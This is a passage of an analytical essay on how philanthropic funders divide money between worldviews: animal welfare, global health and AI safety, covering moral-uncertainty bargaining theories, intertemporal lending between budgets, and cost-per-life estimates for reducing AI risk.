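| | Lives saved | Years of animal suffering averted |
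|---|---|---|
| Year one: $5,000 moves to animals | −1 | +50,000 |
| Year two: $5,000 moves back to people | +1 | −25,000 |
| Total change | 0 | +25,000 |

The funder saves as many lives as before and averts 25,000 more years of suffering. If it moves back $7,500 instead of $5,000, it saves half a life more on average and still averts 12,500 more years of suffering, so it does more good by both standards. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement, meaning at least one side gains and nobody loses.

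However, the trade improves only the totals. Someone dies in the first year who would otherwise have lived, and someone else survives in the second. A donor who adds up lives will see no loss, but one who feels a duty to whoever is in danger now may refuse the trade.

### Exchange rates that nobody chose

By leaving its budget unchanged in the first year, the funder acts as if a human life were worth about 50,000 years of animal suffering. If it thought a life was worth less than that, it should have moved money to animals, and if it thought a life was worth more, it should have moved money to people. In the second year it acts as if a life were worth 25,000 years, although nobody at the funder has changed their mind about animals.

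Real grants are made in discrete amounts, so Sempere works out a range for the rate. Suppose a funder makes a grant that does 10 units of good for people and rejects an equally expensive one that would do 2 units of good for animals. It also makes an animal grant worth 3 units and rejects an equally expensive human grant worth 5. If both decisions were right, one human unit is worth more than 0.2 animal units and less than 0.6. The funder contradicts itself only if another year's decisions imply a range that doesn't overlap with this one, such as 0.8 to 1.5.

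Sempere finds it inelegant that a funder might in effect value a salmon at 0.01% of a human in one year and 10% in another. If every animal but one koala died, a funder with a fixed animal budget would spend all of it on the koala. Michael St. Jules replied in the comments on *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that this problem is a reason to divide the budget by worldview instead of by cause. People who hold Open Philanthropy's animal-inclusive worldview also care about humans, so they would stop spending on the koala and help people. Sempere accepted the point.

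It removes the koala problem but not the waste in the two-year example. If the animal-inclusive staff think a human life is worth 10,000 years of animal suffering, they will choose animals in both years, while staff with the human-centred worldview will choose people in both. Each group values animals consistently, but both would gain from moving money between the years.

### Saving and borrowing

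The AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out in the same discussion that a funder with only one worldview would also have this problem if it spent a constant amount each year. The animal staff in the example could avert the extra 25,000 years of suffering on their own by spending $5,000 more in the first year and $5,000 less in the second. The waste comes from fixing each year's budget, and a funder can avoid much of it by letting each bucket's staff save money or spend it early. Sempere called this a good point too, though he still disliked having no settled rate between causes.

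Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan already allowed for some of this by proposing that each bucket have its own standards for making grants or saving money. Sempere quotes the proposal as a sign that the organisation had the flaw he describes. Separate standards do leave the exchange rate between buckets unsettled, but staff who can choose when to spend their bucket's capital can spend more in years with better grant opportunities.

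A bucket with no reserves must borrow to spend early. In the example, the human-centred staff could lend the animal staff $5,000 in the first year. Both gain if the animal staff repay more than $5,000 but less than $10,000 in the second year.

Moving money between budgets also disrupts the organisations that depend on it. Karthik Tadepalli, another commenter, imagined an animal welfare budget that went from $100 million to $20 million to $300 million in successive years, and thought it would be very hard to keep organisations running on it. Sempere suggested rebalancing every few years, or counting the extra value of money that grantees can rely on. Either would reduce the disruption, but the funder would give up some of the gains. If cutting the animal budget in the second year did as much damage as the trade did good, the fixed split would have been the better policy.

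### Lending to AI safety

If transformative AI might arrive within a few years, longtermists have good reason to spend early. Malaria will probably still be killing children in ten years, so near-termists could lend longtermists money now and expect a larger sum back later.

Suppose the near-termists consider lending the longtermists $100 million for ten years. They think a dollar will do 80% as much good then as now. They also see a 30% chance that the repayment will be worthless to them, because AI will have either caused a catastrophe or made the world so rich that few people need aid. They should ask for at least $179 million, since 0.7 × 0.8 × $179 million is about $100 million. If the longtermists expect a dollar to do only a third as much good in ten years, they gain by repaying anything up to $300 million, so a repayment of $200 million would suit both groups.

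If both sides thought there was a 70% chance the money would be worthless by then, the near-termists would need about $417 million in repayment. The longtermists might still agree, since they too would expect little use for the money, but they would be promising to repay more than four times what they had borrowed. If AI then stalled, the debt would fall due just when longtermist work looked least urgent, and the donors might already have cut its budget. At Coefficient Giving the same people oversee both buckets, so they could enforce the deal, but they would have to honour it after changing their minds about AI.

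Ngo also worried that people concerned about AI might grow more alarmed every year and keep borrowing more from farm animal welfare, always promising to repay when they became less alarmed. A separate animal budget is partly meant to protect that funding in case those people are badly wrong, so a funder can't let them decide how urgent their own cause is. Ngo suggested they make concrete predictions about what would raise or lower their alarm, though he thought working these out would take a lot of new research. A funder could also cap the debt, for instance at one year's longtermist budget.

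Sempere replied that if the AI staff are right to be more alarmed each year, a funder that protects its animal budget gives up a larger reduction in catastrophic risk each year for every animal it helps. Ngo agreed that this was unappealing but thought that trying to maximise a single total would lead to worse results. For AI, the choice depends largely on whether the growing alarm reflects new evidence or shared enthusiasm, and predictions made in advance would be very useful for telling which.

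The longtermists could also lend to the near-termists. In 2024, when Open Philanthropy struggled to find enough excellent AI safety projects, the near-termists could have spent some of the longtermists' money on vaccines and returned a larger sum in 2026. The longtermists would have done better by lending the money than by investing it only if the near-termists had promised a higher return than the market was likely to pay.

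### A parliament of moral theories

Philosophers have tried to work out what deals between a person's moral views should look like, usually by imagining a representative for each view. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) give each moral theory delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates believe that a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote. This belief gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with small minorities.

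In their example, Kira chooses between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% confidence in a theory that counts only human welfare, under which she should choose the pie because she would enjoy it most. Her other theories count against eating pork, and one of them, in which she has 10% confidence, also counts against eating clams. The delegates would probably settle on the curry, which few of them rank first but none strongly opposes.

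A parliament deciding how to spend a charitable budget would probably divide it, for the same reason as the people in Karnofsky's story about a fortune. If returns diminish, a guaranteed share is better than a chance of controlling all the money.

But the parliament can contradict itself. Suppose three equally credible theories rank budgets A, B and C, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Whichever budget the funder adopts, most delegates would vote to replace it with another.

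Newberry and Ord also concede that a parliament that makes decisions one at a time can make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than some other series. If it meets each January to set only that year's budget, it can't agree to the two-year trade in a case like Sempere's. Deciding everything at once would solve this, but nobody could work out a lifetime's decisions in a single sitting. A foundation could compromise by setting budgets for several years at a time.

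### Bargaining by formula

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the vote with a formula from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. For two theories, the person chooses the option with the highest value of:

(first theory's gain)^p × (second theory's gain)^q

Here p and q are the person's confidence in the two theories, and each gain is the improvement over what would happen if the representatives failed to agree. Suppose a donor has 60% confidence in a theory that favours fighting poverty and 40% in one that favours helping animals. Suppose also that each extra dollar does the same amount of good, and that neither cause gets anything without an agreement. If poverty gets a share x of the money, the formula becomes x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4. This equals 0 if either cause gets everything and 0.50 if the money is split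 evenly. It is highest, at 0.51, when poverty gets 60% and animals get 40%, which matches the donor's confidence in each theory.

The formula doesn't require a common scale for comparing theories. Multiplying all of one theory's numbers by a trillion multiplies every option's score by the same amount, so the same option still scores highest. Longtermists therefore can't get a larger share just by pointing out how many people might live in the future. This protects other causes from being outweighed, but it is a serious fault if the longtermists are right about what is at stake.

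The result also depends on what would happen without an agreement, and because the bargainers are imaginary, there is no fact about that. In addition, the formula rates spending 60% of the money on poverty the same as tossing a weighted coin with a 60% chance of spending all of it on poverty. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their giving would be just as happy with the coin.

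Their most important objection is that the answer depends on how a person groups decisions. In one example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She is equally torn between utilitarianism, which slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours the work on extinction, and common-sense morality, which strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless. If she applies the formula to each decision separately, she tosses a coin each time. If she applies it to both together, she lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, following each theory on the decision where its preference is strong. A funder that sets each year's budget separately misses similar compromises.

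In the 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively ranked bargaining below at least one version of the usual approach, which averages the theories' verdicts. By 2024 they had concluded that bargaining was neither obviously superior nor "clearly inferior" (quoted in Kaczmarek and colleagues).

### Owning a share and trading it

*The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* deals with Sempere's problem most directly. In Harry Lloyd's theory, each moral view has a representative who owns a share of the person's money and can sign contracts about the future.

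In one of Lloyd's examples, two representatives each own half of $100 that the person must spend now and half of another $100 that arrives later (Lloyd uses units of a resource instead of dollars). The first representative's favourite project is available only now, and the second's only later. Each values a dollar spent on its own favourite at 10 and a dollar spent on the other's at 1. A third project, which each values at 2 per dollar, is available at both times. Without a contract, each spends $50 on its favourite and $50 on the third project, and each values the result at (50 × 10) + (100 × 2) + (50 × 1) = 750. If they agree to spend the first $100 on the first representative's favourite and the later $100 on the second's, each values the result at (100 × 10) + (100 × 1) = 1,100, or 47% more.

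Longtermists who expect AI soon resemble the first representative in Lloyd's example, because their best opportunities may not last. But near-termists resemble the second only if they expect their best opportunities to come later. Coefficient Giving thinks safe transformative AI would reduce the need for aid, so near-termists have less reason to trade money now for money later than the example assumes.

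Kaczmarek and colleagues, including Lloyd, develop a similar theory called the moral marketplace. Donors split their money in proportion to their confidence in each moral theory, unless another split would be better under every theory. In the paper's example, Jane is equally torn between the view that creating happy people is good and the view that creating people is wrong. If she gives half her money to a fertility programme and half to contraception, the effects cancel out. Malaria nets are good under both views, though not the best option under either, so she should give everything to the nets.

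They also answer the case of Jenny by arguing that a person should consider together all the plans they can decide on now. That excludes a plan for the rest of their life but easily includes Jenny's two choices. A foundation can decide on a five-year budget, so by this reasoning it should look for trades across all five years.

The theories still need a rule for setting the repayment. In the two-year example, any repayment between $5,000 and $10,000 benefits both sides. If the two sides count equally, the Nash formula picks $7,500. A more stubborn negotiator might get $9,000, and then the implied value of an animal's suffering would depend on bargaining skill. Sempere calls such values "dangling" and doubts that a donor would want them. He would rather the donor work out what each kind of good is worth and then move money until the last dollar spent on each cause does equal good. In 2023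 he thought better estimates would cost Open Philanthropy less than $10 million, out of a fortune in the tens of billions. He admitted, though, that methods for comparing longtermist work were still very rudimentary.

Sempere told Ngo that people can estimate their own values by reflection, much as they estimate probabilities. St. Jules objected that this assumes the donor has a single coherent set of values to discover. If the donor does, Sempere's approach is better than bargaining. If not, bargaining still lets a funder avoid obvious waste, and it requires only that each group of staff forecast its own opportunities. In both cases, the funder should give up rigid annual shares but can keep dividing its money.

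### Simnegar's case for animals

Trading across years doesn't help if one cause does far more good than the other every year. In *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare*, Simnegar (2023) argued that animal welfare is such a cause. Open Philanthropy had been giving it an average of 17% of its near-termist money, and Simnegar wanted that share to rise over several years until it approached a majority.

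The argument relied on research by Rethink Priorities, a group to which Open Philanthropy had given $315,500 in 2021 to study how much different animals' welfare should count. From the group's results, Simnegar calculated that campaigns to free hens from cages did about 1,000 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities. Even if the next campaign did only a tenth as much good per dollar as the average one so far, it would still do 100 times as much as those charities.

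Simnegar tested the moral assumptions, which many people will doubt. If pleasure and pain make up only 1% of what matters in a human life, the ratio falls from 1,000 to about 10. It also falls to 10 if a unit of human welfare counts 100 times as much as the same amount of animal welfare. To make the two causes equal, a funder would have to accept something like the 1% figure and also weight human welfare ten times as heavily as animal welfare. Simnegar thought such views hard to defend. In one study, people with chronic muscle and joint pain said they would rather take an 80% chance of a cure and a 20% chance of death than go on living in pain, which suggests that pain is a large part of what matters to them.

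Emily Oehlsen, who led Open Philanthropy's global health and wellbeing grants, replied that Open Philanthropy's own estimates put the gap within a factor of 10, and that an error of that size was quite possible. She read Simnegar's figure as implying that moving a hen to better conditions for 0.85 years was worth as much as a year of human life. Open Philanthropy had so far focused on finding the best grants within each area and had not tested whether its comparisons between people and animals were consistent. It was also unsure whether to try to equalise the value of the last dollar spent on each. If it decided to, and the difference proved large, it would probably change each area's share of the budget after giving staff plenty of notice.

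Even a much smaller gap would justify a large shift if Open Philanthropy did want to equalise the value of the next dollar for animals and for people. Under Karnofsky's rule that ten times the money does about twice the good, the value of the next dollar halves when funding rises about 2.7 times. If the next dollar for animals does twice as much good as the next dollar for people, and the value of the human dollar stays the same, the animal share should rise from 17% to about 46%. If the animal dollar does four times as much good, animals should get all the near-termist money. So the smaller estimate justifies the 17% only if the gap is close to zero or favours people.

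The researcher Carl Shulman gave a better reason to doubt the ratio of 1,000. He thought Rethink Priorities had largely assumed its conclusion by fixing the value of a human and estimating animals relative to it, a form of the two-envelope problem. If moral weight might grow with the amount of computation in a brain, fixing the animal's value instead would make humans count for far more. But Shulman still favoured animal work over Open Philanthropy's other global health and wellbeing grants at the margin, because so few others funded it. Simnegar emphasised this agreement in a follow-up, *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin*, which also quotes a critic who preferred to weigh animals by their neurons. A human has about 389 times as many neurons as a chicken, while Rethink Priorities' median estimate was that a chicken has about a third of a human's capacity for welfare. Switching to neurons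 would still favour the hens, but it would cut the ratio from 1,000 to about 8.

Simnegar also argued that controversy alone could not justify denying animals a majority, since Open Philanthropy had given AI risk most of its longtermist money in 2017, 2019 and 2021 although many thoughtful people doubted the danger. The comparison is only partly fair, because people who disagree about whether AI or pandemics are more dangerous can share a standard, such as the chance that civilisation survives, while many people who disagree about hens and children do not.

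In an interview excerpted in *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, Berger describes how far apart worldviews can be. One person thinks a day of suffering in a cage is similarly bad for a chicken and a human, while another would trade "an infinite number of chicken-days for any human experience". A funder that takes both views seriously can reserve money for the second, however cheaply it can help hens. If the funder divides near-termist money in proportion to its confidence in each worldview, and the animal-inclusive staff spend their whole share on animals, a 17% share for animals implies 17% confidence in the animal-inclusive worldview. The majority share Simnegar argues for would require more than 50% confidence. Open Philanthropy could have answered much of the criticism by publishing its own confidence figure.

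## Whether AI risk belongs to only one worldview

If more than one worldview supports work on AI risk, a funder's confidence in each worldview is not enough to determine AI's share of funding. In 2018 Open Philanthropy put AI in the longtermist bucket, because reducing catastrophic risks looked like the best way to improve civilisation's long-run prospects. But a catastrophe in the next few decades would also kill people who are alive now. In the same text, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that a large enough reduction in such a risk could justify the spending for their sake alone.

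### Counting only people alive today

Suppose $100 million of AI safety work lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. On average, the work saves 80,000 lives, at $1,250 each. The leading health charities save a life for about $5,000, so the AI work saves about four times as many lives per dollar, without counting future generations.

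With $100 million, the health charities would save 20,000 people. To match them, the AI work has to lower the risk by 0.00025 points, or one in 400,000:

| Reduction in risk from $100 million | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 percentage points | 80,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.00025 percentage points | 20,000 | $5,000 |
| 0.00005 percentage points | 4,000 | $25,000 |

The last row matches Cotra's 2021 estimate of the least effective grant that longtermists should still make. A near-termist would buy malaria nets instead.

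The whole argument depends on how much a grant reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. The $160 million grant to Resolution, for example, would have to lower the risk by one in 250,000 to match the health charities.

In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), Eli Lifland roughly estimated the cost of saving a life by reducing AI risk. He started from an old guess by 80,000 Hours that an extra $100 million a year would cut the risk by 1%. He assumed that the spending would have to last 30 years and that the total risk was 10%, a figure from Toby Ord. On those assumptions, $3 billion lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points and saves 8 million lives, at $375 each. His figures for other causes were $4,500 for health charities and the equivalent of $450 for animal welfare. Since such estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100, Lifland concluded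 that AI was roughly level with the near-term causes. Ranking it far above them probably requires caring about future people.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk was probably very cost-effective, but that tens of billions would follow. He guessed that a dollar given at that point would do 10 to 100 times less good. That would raise Lifland's estimate from $375 per life to between $3,750 and $37,500, so AI work might or might not be more cost-effective than malaria nets. Another reader of Lifland's post objected to a separate estimate of $125 to $1,250 per life for existential risks in general. That estimate came from a proposal about what funders should be willing to pay, which can't show that any project saves lives that cheaply.

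A third objection was that people alive today will grow old and die over the century, so a later catastrophe would take fewer years of life from them. This objection matters less for Open Philanthropy's near-termism, which also counts people born within its 50-year limit. A stricter rule that counted only beings already alive would also exclude most cage-free campaigns, since the hens that benefit have usually not hatched when the donor gives.

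Open Philanthropy also described a looser near-termism that counts future generations, but only up to 10 to 100 times the number of people alive today. Even at the lower limit, preventing extinction is worth about ten times as much as in the table, so the break-even reduction falls to 0.000025 points and the grant in the last row becomes twice as good as malaria nets.

A few months before Lifland, the blogger Scott Alexander had based a case for working on AI risk on the lives of people alive today. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), he wrote that unaligned AI might kill his readers and everyone they knew, so they could worry about it without a theory about the year 30,000. He calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse was worth about 7,000 lives, which would cost $30 million to save through GiveWell's charities. He thought $30 million could probably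 reduce the risk by much more than that, which Lifland found far from obvious. Alexander later said that his longtermism amounted to the thought that extinction would be extra bad, even compared with billions of deaths.

### What a government would pay

Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley also leave out future generations, but they compare the cost of preventing catastrophes with what the US government already pays to save lives. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, they propose a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion. They expect it to lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit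 is $1.27 trillion. The benefit is still $646 billion when discounted at 7% a year for ten years, and about 80% of it goes to Americans who are already alive.

A philanthropist has cheaper ways to save lives than a transport department does. Worldwide, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million people, so the programme costs $80,000 per life, which is 16 times the health charities' cost. At the 0.5 points that Shulman and Thornley consider more likely, it costs $16,000 per life. Lifland raised the same objection to an earlier version of Shulman's argument, saying that a donor who can help anyone in the world should compare AI work with the best alternatives anywhere.

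The AI part of the programme might be more cost-effective than the whole. Shulman and Thornley allow it up to $10 billion and do not estimate its effect separately. If it lowered the risk by 0.05 points, it would save 2.5 million people at $4,000 each, but at 0.01 points the cost would be $20,000 each. To defend the 0.1 points for the full programme, they ask readers to imagine all the ways the world might be, given the evidence, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This makes the claim easier to understand, but it is still a judgement.

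### Which buckets should pay

Suppose a funder sets aside $500 million for longtermist work, $300 million for helping people in the near term and $200 million for animal welfare. If AI safety is the best option by both longtermist and near-term human standards, it could receive $800 million. Worldview diversification would then protect funding for animal welfare but not for malaria prevention.

In practice, the health money might not move to AI. Longtermists who follow Cotra's figure would keep funding AI work until saving a present life cost $25,000, so they would already have funded any AI project that could do it for less than $5,000. Near-termists would need to contribute only if the longtermist money ran out first, and in 2024 good projects were scarcer than money. The separate allocation to straightforward charity also protects funding for GiveWell's recommendations, whatever near-termist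 staff conclude about AI.

The case for funding AI risk work from the animal bucket is weaker. Alexander asked whether Lifland's estimate of the harm from an AI catastrophe counted the animal suffering that the catastrophe would end. Staff who give animals great weight can't dismiss that question, and the answer could reverse their view of the work.

Buckets could also share the cost of a grant. Suppose near-termists will pay up to $5,000 to save a life, and a $10 million AI project would save 800 present lives on average. At $12,500 a life, near-termists wouldn't fund the project alone, but they could contribute up to $4 million if longtermists paid the rest. In a comment on Chappell's proposal, discussed below, Siebe Rozendal complained that buckets treat a cause as if it scored zero by every standard but one. Joint funding would fix this, although each side would be tempted to understate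 the project's value and let the other pay.

Near-termists and longtermists would not always want the same AI projects. The philosopher William MacAskill, replying to Alexander, called the agreement between them fragile. Safe AI could bring enormous benefits to people alive now, perhaps including much longer lives, so near-termists might want to speed it up. Suppose a one-year delay lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, which saves 8 million present lives on average, but AI would have prevented 20 million deaths in that year. A near-termist should oppose the delay, while a longtermist would probably support it. MacAskill also worried that people might control AI but use it to make bad values permanent. Near-termists would have much less reason to fund work on that danger.

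### Chappell's alternative categories

The philosopher Richard Chappell would keep the divided budget but change the worldviews. Chappell (2024), in *EA "Worldviews" Need Rethinking*, argues that the human-centred, near-termist bucket lacks a good philosophical basis. He sees little uncertainty about whether a being's species matters in itself, or about whether only present beings count. Without a preference for humans, a funder that considers only near-term effects may have to put shrimp before poor people. He proposes three other buckets:

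- Pure suffering reduction would cover animal welfare, along with help for humans that has few wider benefits, such as end-of-life care.
- Reliable global capacity growth would cover global health, because healthy people can go on to solve problems and help others.
- High-impact long shots would cover AI safety and other speculative attempts to improve the future.

To divide the money, the funder would ask how much it trusts explicit estimates of expected value, and how the full value of improving human lives, including the resulting benefits to others, compares with the value of relieving suffering.

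AI safety would again belong to one bucket, because its estimates are speculative rather than because its beneficiaries live in the future. The calculation that produced $1,250 per life would not justify moving health money to AI safety, since a funder that distrusts such calculations has the same reason to distrust them when the beneficiaries are alive today. Open Philanthropy considered a similar division in 2018, with sequence and cluster thinking as separate worldviews, but it kept its three main ones.

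The AI researcher Rohin Shah doubted that global health work would stay much the same under the new categories. He argued that a funder trying to build capacity would choose people by how much they could contribute later, which might mean abandoning those in extreme poverty. It would also spend more on education, and would either care less about infant deaths or start encouraging births. Chappell answered that the much lower cost of saving a life in poor countries probably outweighs differences in what people go on to contribute. Another commenter, David T, said many donors value saving a human life for its own sake, and none of the three categories is built around that.

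Chappell had also argued that common-sense priorities deserve some weight because good principles nobody has yet identified might support them. Ben Millwood replied that common sense is reliable mainly where it has been tested. For example, traditional ways of preparing manioc removed its cyanide even though the cooks could not detect the poison. Giving to charity provides no comparable feedback, so a cause may stay popular even if it isn't a good one.

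Michael St. Jules found a deeper difficulty with Chappell's two questions, which Chappell calls largely empirical. A funder can put probabilities on the answers to empirical questions and average the results, so it doesn't need separate buckets. St. Jules would instead separate worldviews by their moral theories and their attitudes to risk and ambiguity. A funder can't average away distrust of calculation in the same way, so Chappell's question about trust is more than an empirical one. In *The train to crazy town*, Chappell (2026) defends dividing resources among imagined agents, each representing a credible moral view, so that no single view can dominate the rest.

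### The complaint that AI gets too little

Some economists think society should spend far more on AI safety, even if future generations count for nothing. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from a formula for the best ratio of safety spending to consumption:

effectiveness of spending × risk of extinction × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum. He takes the risk to be 1%, and values an average American's remaining life at 180 times a year's consumption. The result is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. In most of his scenarios, a country should spend at least 1% of its GDP each year, which for the United States is nearly $300 billion. The exceptions are scenarios where the risk is low and spending is ineffective, and in some of them the best amount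 is zero.

Growiec and Prettner go further in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They calculate that even at a 1% risk, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, and they call the present underinvestment "colossal". But their calculation assumes that the spending removes the risk completely, which no AI safety programme can do.

These results strengthen the claim that AI risk is neglected, but they support giving it a larger share only if additional grants would work. People who expect transformative AI within a few years can add that a divided budget reserves money for problems that could wait. A longtermist would say that if the danger peaks in three years, spending on bed nets for 2035 should not compete with spending on safety research now.

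That complaint applies more to slow spending than to a divided budget. Suppose a foundation has $20 billion and reserves half for longtermist work. If it spends $1 billion a year on AI, $7 billion of the reserved money is left after three years. Giving longtermists the other $10 billion would not have reduced the risk any further in that time. The division holds back longtermist work only if longtermists can spend their full $10 billion well and still have excellent grants to make. A funder that takes short timelines seriously should therefore spend the longtermist bucket early, before it takes money from the others.

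### Thorstad's case that AI gets too much

David Thorstad, a philosopher who used to work at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, thinks longtermists overstate the value of preventing extinction. He told the podcast Into AI Safety that he wants people to spend more time and money on today's pressing problems.

In *Podcast interview with David Thorstad on existential risk*, Thorstad argues that two common longtermist beliefs are in tension: that extinction is quite likely, and that the future will be astronomically valuable if humanity survives this century. Suppose the risk of extinction is the same in every century. If humanity survives this one, the average number of further centuries it survives is (1 − r)/r, where r is the risk per century. At a risk of 0.1%, that is 999 centuries, but at 20% it is only four. The higher the risk, the less there is to gain by surviving this century,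 unless the risk soon falls and stays low, a possibility philosophers call the time of perils.

Karnofsky's 2018 case for longtermism relied on a similar assumption. He saw more than a 10% chance that a civilisation which survived the next few hundred years could become very large, overwhelmingly good and much safer than today's. If there is a 10% chance of 10,000 safe centuries and a 90% chance that the 20% risk per century continues, the average future lasts about 1,004 centuries, compared with four if the risk is certain to continue. Thorstad's argument therefore weakens the case for longtermism most if the chance of lasting safety is far below 10%, and there is little direct evidence on whether it is.

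Thorstad also argues that the risk is much lower than many effective altruists believe. This objection matters more to near-termists, because a lower risk means fewer present lives at stake. If the total risk from AI is 0.1% instead of 10%, and the same spending still removes a hundredth of it, Lifland's $375 per life becomes $37,500. Malaria nets would then be a much better choice.

The evidence for a high figure is mostly opinion. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley note that small changes in wording had an implausibly large effect on the answers to an earlier survey of this kind.

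The blogger Bentham's Bulldog disputes Thorstad's mathematics in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, and mentions an estimate that the future could hold 10⁵² people. Dividing that number by a trillion still leaves 10⁴⁰, so Thorstad's corrections will hardly move someone who accepts such figures and the fanaticism that can come with them. The corrections should matter more to Coefficient Giving, which divides its funding largely by how credible it finds each worldview. If Thorstad persuaded its staff that the risk estimates were badly inflated, they could cut AI's share without first deciding how many people might ever live.

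### A mostly utilitarian list

The three worldviews of 2018 differ over whose welfare counts and when, but under each, a funder tries to do as much good as possible. After Cotra's 2021 interview, a reader asked her how Open Philanthropy accounted for moral views outside utilitarianism. She answered that most of its staff did not fully accept utilitarianism, but that many other moral views treat philanthropy as admirable rather than required, so they offer little guidance on where to give. They influenced Open Philanthropy through rules about conduct, such as not misrepresenting one's beliefs even when misrepresenting them would have better results.

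This is a fair account of many moral views, but some favour particular causes. A person who believes in repairing past wrongs may want to help the victims of those wrongs before strangers who would gain more. David T thought the best arguments for farm animal welfare were about people's duty to stop causing suffering, a duty that does not depend on how many hens a dollar can help. Coefficient Giving says its current list of four worldviews is not exhaustive.

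A funder can't support every worldview, and Chappell argues that most don't deserve support because they are poorly justified or even evil. When a commenter objected that this seemed to judge every other worldview by the standards of one, Chappell still held that a funder needs some test of credibility. He is right about that, but a test designed by people who already think in terms of total welfare will tend to admit views like their own.

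Adding more worldviews to the list would not necessarily reduce AI's share of the funding. Some people believe that nobody may expose others to serious danger without their consent. They could support outside scrutiny of AI companies even if it saved fewer lives per dollar than malaria nets, and even if they gave no weight to people not yet born.
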